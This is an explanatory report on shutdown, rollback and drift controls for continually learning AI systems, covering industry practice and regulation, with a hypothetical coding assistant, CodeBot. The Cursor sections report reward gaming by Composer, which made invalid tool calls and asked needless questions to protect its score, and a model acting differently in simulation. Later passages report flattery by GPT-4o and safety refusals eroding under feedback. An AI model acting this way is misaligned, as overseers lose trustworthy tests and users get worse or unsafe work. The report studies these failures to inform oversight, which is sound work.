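# Shutdown and rollback controls for AI systems that keep learning after deployment: feasibility, cost and response speed

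## How deployed AI systems learn, and what it means to stop or revert one

Continual learning is learning that goes on while an AI system is in use, so that its behaviour changes without a separate, newly tested release. Most AI products do not learn this way. Their developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough, then fix the weights, test the result and release it. If a released system causes harm, the two bluntest remedies are shutdown, which stops it for all users, and rollback, which restores an earlier saved state. Both are easier to plan for a system that does not change between releases.

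Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. If every piece of feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily corrupt the model, and well-meaning ones might gradually erode its training. The developer may use the feedback to build a new version, but it tests that version separately before releasing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen, users get the same model that was tested, and the test results hold until the next release.

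Without the freeze, test results go out of date. The Initiative's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users push back when it refuses requests, most of which were made for honest reasons, and it refuses less often. Nobody attacked CodeBot or chose these changes, but after six months the pre-launch test report describes weights no longer in use. Such movement away from tested behaviour is usually called drift, and some proposals would set a limit on it in advance.

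### Four ways a deployed system changes

Deployed systems can change in four ways: frequent retraining, live updates to the weights, small add-ons for each user, and memory. The way a system changes determines what a company would have to stop and what it would have to restore.

Frequent retraining is the closest to ordinary practice. The developer gathers users' reactions, computes new weights, tests them, puts them into service and starts again. The code editor Cursor does this as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and the machines that answer users run copies of the current one. This is not continual learning in the strict sense, since every version is a tested release, though the distinction is less clear when a cycle lasts only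 a few hours.

Live weight updates do away with the separate release. The evidence of their use at scale comes from recommender systems, the models that choose which videos or advertisements to show, and not from chatbots. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, described the one at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. One group of machines goes on training after launch, on the stream of clicks and likes, while a second group answers users. At intervals of minutes the first group sends the second whatever has changed. The models run to several terabytes, too much to copy whole each time, so only the entries for recently active users and items go across; the rest of the network follows on a slower schedule. What users get at any moment is therefore a mixture of newer and older weights. ByteDance saved the state of its training machines once a day, as insurance against machine failure.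 (The same schedule would limit how close anyone could get to the moment before a bad update, though that was not what Liu and colleagues had in mind.)

*CS3* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, now typically puts new weights into service within an hour of the user reactions they were trained on, and often in about thirty minutes. The paper describes this practice as widely adopted in the industry. Some of what Kuaishou's system learns is kept outside the trained weights, in a separate store of running averages, for each user and each item, of what a larger ranking model has computed about them. Restoring last week's weights without also restoring that store would revert only part of the system. A restored copy also takes time to reach every serving machine. According to *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side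 Model Updates* (2025), sending a full set of weights can take minutes, which is why operators usually bundle updates and send only the differences.

Live updating of language models is still at the prototype stage. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves each conversation, with a score, in a buffer. A second process uses the buffer to retrain a small add-on to the model, then loads the revised add-on while the model keeps serving users. In the test, an attacking language model kept adapting its attempts to talk the assistant, an open model with 8 billion weights, out of its instructions. Over 100 scenarios, the best training method raised the share of attacks that the assistant withstood from 27% to 75%. With a different method, reusing each conversation for up to 25 updates helped, but at 50 the training became unstable and performance collapsed.

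The add-on in that prototype is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a set of small matrices that developers train while the underlying model's weights stay frozen. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts an adapter's usual size at about 1% of the model's. The third route is to give each user their own adapter, which is possible because adapters are so small. In *SPRInG* (2026), a method for personalising language models, each user has an adapter of roughly 6 or 12 megabytes, depending on numerical precision, and a small buffer of past interactions. The operator keeps only the latest adapter, so the only earlier state it can restore after a bad update is the shared model with no personalisation.

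Storage need not be the main obstacle. *User as Engram* (2026) estimates that adapters for a million users would take 14.2 terabytes, and that its more compact method, which writes a hundred facts about each user into a model, would take 100 gigabytes. Serving them is harder, because providers keep costs down by running many users' requests together through the same weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the prospects for learning in the weights, notes that separate weights for each user would break up these batches. Testing also gets harder. Wilf-Townsend (2025) observes in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that if models develop according to who uses them, there will be at least as many models as users.

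Persistent memory, the fourth route, does not change the model's weights. The system writes text or data to a store and reads it back in later tasks. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how this works for agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps) built on its Claude models. A memory store is a collection of text files that appears to the agent as a folder, and the agent can edit the files in it. Several agents can share a store, so a wrong note by one can mislead the others. Every edit saves a version. Anthropic may delete versions after 30 days, but it always keeps the recent versions of any file still in the store. There is no restore command, so the developer has to fetch the old version and write its text back into the file. A developer can also attach a store as read-only, which stops the agent from learning by this route but still lets it read what is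 already stored.

Memory counts as continual learning under the definition at the start, because a bad note in memory can change what users get just as a bad weight can, and no tester sees it first. Writers disagree about this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative leaves memory out because it is easier to repair. One can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

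### From a learning pause to a shutdown

Between doing nothing and switching a system off, a company has several options. The table runs from the mildest to the most severe.

| Action | What it does | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Learning pause | Stops further updates to weights or memory | Service to everyone, in the current state |
| Throttling | Limits how many requests the system handles, or how fast | Service at a lower volume |
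| Blocking an account | Cuts off one user or customer | Service to everyone else |
| Disabling a capability | Removes one ability, such as running commands | Everything that does not need that ability |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier saved state in place of the current one | Service, in the older state |
| Shutdown | Stops the system for all users | Nothing |

"Deployment correction" covers changes to a deployed model's availability or abilities in response to risk. A learning pause does not count, because it changes neither. The ranking is rough, because users might hardly notice a rollback to yesterday's checkpoint but complain loudly about a lost capability.

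To see how the actions differ, suppose that CodeBot learns through live updates to weights that all customers share, and that it also keeps memory notes for each team. Users tend to accept code that runs on the first attempt, and code is more likely to do so if it skips checking a server's certificate (the proof that a program has reached the right machine). One Monday, an update shifts the weights enough that CodeBot starts leaving out the check. The code works, but attackers can intercept its connections.

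If the company pauses learning, the flaw doesn't get worse, but every customer still receives unsafe code. Throttling reduces the amount of unsafe code per hour but doesn't make any of it safer. Blocking an account would make sense if one customer had fed CodeBot poisoned examples or were exploiting the flaw. Here the feedback came from thousands of ordinary users and the flaw is in weights they all share, so blocking one account doesn't protect the others. Disabling a capability would help more. The company could stop CodeBot from writing network code, or from saving any code to a customer's files until a person has approved it, and leave the rest of the product running.

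A rollback to Sunday's checkpoint restores the certificate check but discards anything useful CodeBot has learned since. It doesn't change the teams' memory notes, some of which may now include "this project skips certificate checks", or the unsafe code already in customers' programs. Unless the company also pauses learning, the restored CodeBot will train on the same kind of feedback and may well go wrong again. A shutdown stops CodeBot from writing any more unsafe code, but it leaves every customer without an assistant, and the code CodeBot wrote on Monday keeps running.

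In practice, the company would probably disable the capability immediately, pause learning, roll back, and clean up the notes by hand.

### Noticing, deciding, carrying out

A company's response time has three parts. The first, called the detection delay, runs from the start of the harmful change to the alarm. The second is the time the company takes to decide, from the alarm to the order to act. The third is the time it takes to carry out the order, which ends when the last serving machine has changed over.

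Suppose CodeBot's bad update goes live at 9 a.m. on Monday. At noon on Wednesday, a customer's security reviewer reports the missing checks. The company's engineers confirm the fault, argue about whether a rollback is worth the disruption, and order one at 3 p.m. By 3:40 the old checkpoint is running everywhere. It took 51 hours to notice the fault, three hours to decide on the rollback and 40 minutes to carry it out. With these invented figures, doubling the speed of the rollback machinery would save 20 minutes, while noticing the fault twice as fast would save more than a day. In other cases, an alarm may sound within minutes, but the decision may then wait a week for someone with the authority to make it.

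Continual learning complicates the first stretch in particular. If CodeBot updated every thirty minutes, as Kuaishou's recommender often does, about a hundred more updates would follow the bad one before Wednesday noon, and a rollback would discard the good ones too. The earlier state may also be gone by the time anyone notices the problem, for example if agents edit a memory file every day and a bad note goes unnoticed for six weeks. Some harmful changes have no starting time to count from. When CodeBot's refusals weaken over thousands of conversations, no single update is responsible, and somebody has to decide how far to roll back.

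### How far continual learning had come by late 2026

Wilf-Townsend wrote at the end of 2025 that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative agreed in January 2026, and thought continual learning at scale was still fairly distant for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

The visible progress since then has been in memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* names Netflix and the Japanese internet company Rakuten among the feature's users, and reports that memory cut first-pass errors by 97% in Rakuten's agents. This figure comes from a vendor's announcement and gives little idea of how the feature would perform elsewhere. In November 2026 Anthropic's documentation still listed it as a beta. The newsletter Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop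 learning the second we deploy them?*, online by early September 2026, counts more than twenty startups with some form of continual learning at the core of their business. According to the article, memory and revised instructions, often with a person approving each change, are already coming into use because they are cheap and easy to inspect and undo. Routine updates to the weights are harder, since a company first needs good ways to handle poisoned data, forgetting, testing and rollback. Gradient Flow guesses that such updates will first take hold in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback.

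Recommender systems have updated their weights during use for years, and Cursor's coding models come close to doing so. No frontier developer appears to have announced a general-purpose model that does this. The lack of an announcement is only limited evidence that no such model exists, because developers disclose little about how often they update the models they host, and users can't easily tell whether a model has changed since the day before.

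## The view that ordinary release engineering is enough

Release engineering is the work of getting new software versions to users without breaking what they already have. Engineers have long numbered each version, tested it, released it to a few users first, and kept the previous one ready. Companies whose systems learn from users mostly apply the same methods to those systems. They seldom defend this practice at length, so this section infers the case for it from what they do and from the engineering literature.

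The strongest case for this view starts with the systems that already learn from their users at enormous scale. Recommenders have done so for years, and code editors now do too. On this view, a retrained model is one more version of a program. If version 413 causes problems, the operator sends users back to version 412, which is still loaded on its own machines. The switch takes minutes, and nobody has to work out what went wrong first. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used deployment tools already split traffic between versions, release to a small share of users and revert automatically when a health check fails. To address the concern that the system in use may differ from the one that passed the tests, the operator can test every version.

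### One update, step by step

Suppose CodeBot's maker gives up live updates and instead retrains it several times a day. Each cycle starts with the company logging what each user saw and what they did in response. The response can arrive late. Liu and colleagues describe how ByteDance's recommender handles purchases made days after a user sees an item. It keeps the record of what it showed on disk and joins it to the purchase when the purchase comes in.

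Next, the company filters out duplicates, suspected manipulation and ambiguous reactions. It trains on the rest and saves the result as a numbered checkpoint.

The team then runs the same fixed set of tests on the checkpoint and the version now in use. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, a guide for people who build such systems, recommends settling the pass marks, and who decides, before anyone looks at the results. It also warns against relying on averages. In its made-up example, one round of training raises a model's average score on three skills from 65% to 76% but lowers its score on one of them by 15 points, so a check based only on the average would approve the model.

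If the checkpoint passes, it runs in shadow deployment, alongside the current version. It receives copies of live requests, and its answers go to a log instead of to users. This tests the checkpoint on real requests at little risk, but it doesn't show how users would react to the answers, which is a large gap if the developer judges the product by those reactions.

So the company next releases the new version in stages, starting with perhaps 1% of traffic. In a busy product, common faults show up quickly at this stage, though rare ones take longer. If the measurements stay within the limits, the company widens the release. Otherwise, it routes everyone back to the old version. A careful company also pauses learning, because restoring the old weights doesn't restore the data and settings that will be used to train the next version.

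In *AI Application Operations*, Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) developed a similar scheme from workshops and interviews with mostly Swedish companies and public agencies. Under this scheme, projects move from trial to full rollout by meeting thresholds set in advance. They call the thresholds provisional because, in their view, only real use shows whether a system delivers what its owners hoped for.

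### Cursor's checkpoints

Cursor has published more than most companies about running such a cycle on language models. Its models are frozen between releases, so the evidence is about very frequent retraining.

The first of its two systems, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. It runs whenever the user types or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it by reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose a suggestion is worth showing only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor could then score an accepted suggestion at 0.75, a rejected one at −0.25 and silence at 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

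0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. A model trained to maximise this score will therefore stay silent when its suggestion is a long shot. The real formula also takes account of the suggestion's length and of jumps to other places in the code. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher.

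The method works only on data from the model being trained, so each time the weights change, Cursor has to release the new model to users to collect fresh data. Releasing a Tab checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Frequent release is therefore part of the training method, and a company that held each version back for a week of testing would also limit its training to one step a week.

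Composer, the second system, is an agent that edits code and runs commands. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor converts billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions into scores, then tests the retrained model, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. Cursor releases the model if the tests show no significant regression. Jackson and colleagues report gains for one version, Composer 1.5, from a comparison in live use: 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. They don't mention a silent stage or gradual rollout for individual checkpoints, and they don't give a rollback time, so the claim that rollback takes minutes rests here on general software practice, not on a figure from Cursor.

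Cursor openly describes reward gaming, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. In one case, Cursor at first discarded every training example in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call (a structured request to read a file or run a command). Because discarded examples could never earn a bad score, training pushed Composer towards making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting invalid calls as failures.

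The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's score depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write couldn't lower that score. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Programmers often want such questions, but the scoring formula never discouraged them, and the share of sessions with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the formula. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many checkpoints had shipped by then.

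In both cases the company fixed the training and moved on to the next version, and neither account mentions a rollback. Jackson and colleagues draw on this to argue that live use exposes reward hacking. A model that games its score in a simulated environment just gets a higher score, while real users object because they are trying to get something done. "Each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report," they write. They note that this argument depends on the score capturing what users want.

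### A recommender that updates every minute

Monolith, the ByteDance recommender that Liu and colleagues described in 2022, is a better test of the view because it learns continually, and it fits the step-by-step cycle much less well. It sends changed entries for users and items to the serving machines about once a minute, in packages of about 400 megabytes in the paper's worked example. It updates the shared part of the network once a day, when traffic is lowest. New values affect users at once, and Liu and colleagues describe no test between training and serving. There is no numbered version to go back to between daily snapshots.

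ByteDance had a commercial reason to update its models often. Liu and colleagues trained a model on five days of advertising clicks from a public dataset, then simulated live learning on the following two days. They measured how often it ranked an advertisement that someone clicked above one that nobody did. The model scored 79.66% with updates every five hours and 79.80% with updates every half hour. A model that stopped learning after the fifth day scored about 79.4%. These differences are small, but online learning improved the same measure by 14% to 18% on each of seven days when one of ByteDance's own advertising models ran on live traffic.

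The system's developers had expected such rapid updates to need equally frequent snapshots, but they found that one a day was enough. In their example, the model is spread over 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on any given day. One machine then fails about every ten days and loses at most a day of updates. If 15 million daily users are spread evenly across the machines, each failure loses at most one day's feedback from 15,000 people. The shared part of the network changes so slowly that losing a thousandth of a day's updates to it is negligible.

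This argument is sound for broken machines but applies only partly to harmful updates. Rolling back the whole model would discard up to a day of learning for all 15 million users, a thousand times as much. On the public dataset, the model that had learned nothing for up to two days lost less than half a percentage point, so even this loss might be tolerable. The result on the live advertising model suggests that it might hurt. The calculation also counts only the loss of good updates. It leaves out the possibility that a harmful change was made before last night's snapshot, in which case the snapshot contains it.

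### A prototype with more gates

Qin and colleagues built the full staged cycle for a simulated robot arm. The program that plans the robot's actions never changes. The robot's skills (grasping, aligning and placing objects) are separate modules, each of which can be replaced with a new version. The evidence therefore comes from simulation and covers updates to skill modules while the planning program stays fixed.

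A new version passes through seven stages. The system registers it, checks its compatibility, tries it in isolation, runs it in shadow, activates it, monitors it and, if necessary, rolls it back and records what happened. The compatibility check has four parts:

- whether the rest of the system can still call the module;
- whether the existing safety rules still cover everything it can do;
- whether its behaviour has shifted, for example towards more retries or near-violations;
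- whether the system could recover if it failed, which includes whether the old version still loads.

The last of these is unusual because it requires a working rollback path before a new version can be activated. After activation, a monitor tracks the success rate, policy warnings, anomalies and interventions. If any of these crosses a preset threshold, the system can restrict the new version, send it back for more testing or restore the previous version.

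In the screening experiment, Qin and colleagues offered the system 18 good candidates and 24 deliberately spoiled ones. The compatibility check accepted all the good ones and stopped 18 of the bad ones. Qin and colleagues report that later stages caught the other six, which were borderline cases. Shadow running caught 40% of the regressions detected before activation. Testing in isolation had missed one type of regression, unstable retrying.

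A second experiment compared three policies over six rounds of upgrades, repeated 15 times.

| Policy | Task success in the final round | Activated versions that proved unsafe | Episodes that broke a rule or nearly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every new version at once | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Seven-stage cycle | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The safety result is striking, but the figures don't support Qin and colleagues' other conclusion, that the staged cycle keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. Installing every upgrade gained 7.4 percentage points over never upgrading, while the staged cycle gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. Results varied enough between runs that even the 1.9-point gain is uncertain.

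Rollback did less well than screening. The researchers activated upgrades and then disturbed the simulation with sensor noise, delayed motors or objects in unexpected places. About 80% of the rollbacks returned the robot to a safe working state. The researchers estimated that this would have fallen to 58% without the advance check on recovery, mostly by replaying logs with that check switched off rather than rerunning the whole experiment.

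All of this happened in a simulator that can instantly return an object to its earlier position, which no factory can do. The spoiled candidates also had the kinds of faults that the four checks look for. Qin and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that an important next step is to study faults that arise in real training and that the checks' designers have not foreseen.

### Stopping one agent

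Replacing a version affects every user, but operators also want to be able to stop a single agent that is leaking data or running up a bill. Several vendors offered switches for this during 2026. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire customer account. It works at the gateway that connects agents to their models. MuleSoft says that once an operator quarantines an agent, no gateway in the system will carry its traffic and neighbouring agents will reject its requests.

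The stop may be fast, but a person has to order it. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a companion tool that flags suspicious traffic, such as leaks of personal data or attempts to gain extra privileges, for someone to review. It flags nothing unless the customer has written detection rules. Okta, which manages logins and permissions, says its switch never triggers by itself. An administrator must disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its credentials.

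Other products act without waiting, on narrower signals. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that stops the same record from triggering an agent repeatedly, mainly so that customers don't pay for useless work. Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, reports that Nvidia's Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of its crossing a security boundary. Coverage is still incomplete. In November 2026, CrowdStrike's switch could cut an agent off from its model, but according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the company was still developing controls for devices, cloud systems and user identities.

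These descriptions come largely from the vendors and concern access to a model, whether or not the model is learning. For an agent that learns through memory, the switch stops the agent but does not correct its memory. MuleSoft advertises that restoring an agent returns it to the exact state it held before the freeze, so if a bad note in its memory caused the problem, that note is restored too.

### What the gates leave out

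The main objection to relying on release engineering is that a release gate stops only the problems somebody has chosen to measure. Cursor's published results cover edits kept, users annoyed and time saved, and ByteDance's cover clicks. These measure product quality, and a model can improve on all of them while becoming more dangerous. Monitoring in the wider industry is not much broader. Jönsson and colleagues cite a review which found that most monitoring tracks technical quantities such as speed, accuracy and drift, with little attention to fairness or privacy.

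CodeBot's missing certificate check would pass such gates, because users would accept more of the code and complain less, and the staged release would widen on schedule. Qin and colleagues give a similar example of a robot whose new grasping module squeezes 40% harder and skips an alignment step. The module is quicker and drops fewer objects, so a conventional staged release would promote it, even though anomalies have risen from 5% to 18% and the rollback procedure relied on the skipped step. The best-known real case is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, though that model was not learning continually. The update did well in small-scale preference tests but then flattered users excessively. AI Engineer notes that no release test had measured this behavior.

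Test results can mislead even when the right test exists. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulation. This is a reason to test on live traffic and to trust the earlier gates less.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose each new version refuses 0.5% fewer dangerous requests than the one before, and the gate compares each version only with its predecessor and treats a drop that small as noise. At one version every five hours, CodeBot goes through 144 versions in a month, after which it refuses fewer than half the dangerous requests it originally did.

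Operators can address this last problem well by comparing every candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor. AI Engineer recommends a permanent set of old test cases for a similar purpose. Operators also have a reasonable answer to the rest of the objection. Once someone has identified a harm, the company can write a test for it and run that test on every later version. Staged release limits how many people encounter a fault that nobody had thought of. Composer's excessive questions support the operators' view, since ordinary monitoring caught the problem even though no one seems to have predicted it.

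How well ordinary release engineering works depends on whether users notice a fault and object to it. Programmers notice and dislike it when an assistant stops editing their code, but they don't notice a missing certificate check. They may well like being flattered or having fewer requests refused, in which case their feedback trains the next version further in the wrong direction. The approach also depends on the first occurrence of a harm being minor enough to learn from, which is usually true of a bad code suggestion but less obviously true of an agent with access to a company's servers.

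Bug reports may also arrive more slowly. Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer background jobs and hear from users only every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer because users will be judging a finished piece of work. By then, though, the agent will have done several hours of work that nobody has looked at.

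## The view that learning should be limited in advance

Some regulators and governance researchers would rather decide in advance what a system may learn, and use shutdown and rollback only when that decision turns out to be wrong. Companies that rely on release engineering instead let the system learn and then check the result.

Supporters of advance limits argue partly that an emergency control does nothing until somebody notices a problem, which took more than two days in CodeBot's case. A limit on learning applies from the first update, and people can debate where to set it without the pressure of an outage.

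The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds a technical reason to limit learning in advance. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn new things, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and nothing protects it from being overwritten. A company that lets those weights change freely therefore lets the refusals change too, even if it doesn't mean to.

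Wilf-Townsend asks who would control a model that keeps learning after release. Suppose an insurance agent's software learns from daily use to discriminate illegally by race. The developer's precautions worked on the day of release, and the agent neither intended the change nor had the skill to spot it. If every user's copy can diverge like this, regulators may prefer to control in advance how developers allow models to change. Wilf-Townsend leaves open whether it will be technically possible to permit some kinds of learning and exclude others.

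### A change plan approved with the product

Medical device regulators have done the most to turn this idea into a procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that wants to make a significant change normally has to apply again, which is a heavy burden if it retrains its software every few months. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that lets FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The plan limits learning, but FDA offers it as a way to allow more change than before.

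The FDA's non-binding guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. One of its hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms.

The first part describes the change. Here, false alarms must fall significantly, while the share of real emergencies that the software catches must stay within a stated margin of the original figure. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes, each of which the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will apply the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same ones.

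The second part is the protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who do the retraining. It compares each new version with the latest version, and also with the original device to guard against slow losses like that of CodeBot's refusals. If a version fails and the fault lies in the planned change, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version.

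The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the maker carries out all of them.

FDA's examples also show how easily a maker can end up outside its plan. In one, the retrained alarm software can predict instability before it begins, which the old version couldn't do. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker has to apply again before it can offer the software for that use. In another, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings carries out a change that is in its plan, but has to apply again because it must judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. A maker that departs from its plan and sells the device anyway risks seizure of the product or a court injunction.

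The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software applies the updates automatically, and suggests that makers limit how far those updates can go. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes the same three parts in that version and cautions that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

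Hardly any makers seem to be asking for such permission. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing adaptive medical AI, says that makers generally lock their devices once they have authorisation. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one update that did go through such a plan. The update was to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original on patients whose data was not used in the retraining, and to do no worse than its predecessor in subgroups of patients. Fibresolve is a locked device, so the update replaced one tested, frozen model with another.

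Most makers don't use a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Other samples give higher shares. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024. The consultancy Innolitics, in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), found references to plans in 12 of 86 authorisations from the second quarter of 2026. The samples are too different to show a trend, and none of these counts identifies a device that learns continuously. They concern planned updates to frozen models, so they don't show how well a plan would constrain a system that changes every hour.

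### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains a similar bargain for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and safety components of certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

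A "substantial modification" makes an AI system legally new, so it needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the first assessment and the technical documentation. Article 15 of the Act also requires providers of such systems to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later learning.

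The Act doesn't specify how much detail "determined in advance" requires, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes, while a European provider has some freedom to describe them broadly and so avoid later assessments. CERRE illustrates the uncertainty with a retailer's tool for ranking job applicants. In one case, the retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, the retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets considered even though the code and training data stay the same. Either change could be routine or substantial, depending largely on what the first assessment anticipated. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

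Another of CERRE's examples is more troubling for the whole approach because everyone in it follows the rules. A hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards. The second raises an alarm sooner for patients the first scored as high-risk. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under a plan it declared in advance, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. Because the scores now mean something slightly different, the alarm system may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

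Article 14 of the Act deals with stopping. A provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These people work for the organisation using the system. A nurse who halts the hospital's alarm software has not shut it down for other hospitals, and the article sets no time limit and doesn't require a way back to an earlier version. Article 20 covers the provider, which must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the rules. (Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act start from the other end, with the ability to shut a system down.)

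None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

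General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. A substantial modification is a change from an assessed starting point, and CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have none because nobody has assessed them for a defined purpose. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, some of which depend on how much computing power was used in training. Wilf-Townsend observes that training compute becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities if the model keeps gaining new ones while in use.

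### Proposals for general-purpose models

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offers four suggestions for addressing this gap, and describes none of them as fully developed. The first is a drift bound, which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the state that evaluators tested. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation.

The second is a detailed log of what the model learned from its users, so that investigators could work out afterwards how its behaviour changed. A log would help a company decide how far to roll back, but investigators might not learn much from it. CodeBot's log for the bad Monday would show thousands of programmers accepting code that ran, and no single entry would look wrong. It would also contain a lot of customers' private code.

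The third suggestion is to build the model in two parts, a stable one that holds the safety behaviour and a changeable one that learns. This is straightforward when the parts are separate programs, as in Qin and colleagues' robot, whose planning program stayed fixed while its skills changed. It's harder inside a language model. Developers could freeze the main weights and train only a small adapter, but the adapter would still change the model's output. In the prototype by Fallah and colleagues, training the adapter alone made the assistant much harder to attack. Bad feedback could presumably train an adapter to make the assistant easier to attack, even with the main weights frozen. A separate, frozen filter that checks the model's answers would be better protected, though it can block only what it recognises.

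The last approach is continuous certification, in which regulators would monitor the model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Auditors would need lasting access to the training data, the updates and the current weights. The Initiative also wants test reports to state how long their results remain valid. If each user has a separate version of the model, somebody would have to monitor every version, and Wilf-Townsend warns that this could raise real privacy concerns.

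### Measuring drift

The Initiative doesn't choose a measure of distance for its drift bound. An obvious candidate is to give the tested model and the current one the same requests and compare how often each gives each kind of answer. For a given request, let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the tested model gives an answer of type *a*, and *q*(*a*) the probability for the current model. The total variation distance is

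*d* = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|,

where the sum runs over all types of answer. It is 0 if the two models behave identically and 1 if they never give the same type of answer. The drift of the whole system is then the average of *d* over a sample of ordinary requests.

Suppose that, when a programmer asks for code that connects to a server, the tested CodeBot includes the certificate check 97% of the time, leaves it out 1% of the time and writes no code in the remaining 2%. After the bad update the figures are 7%, 91% and 2%. On these requests,

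*d* = ½ (0.90 + 0.90 + 0) = 0.90,

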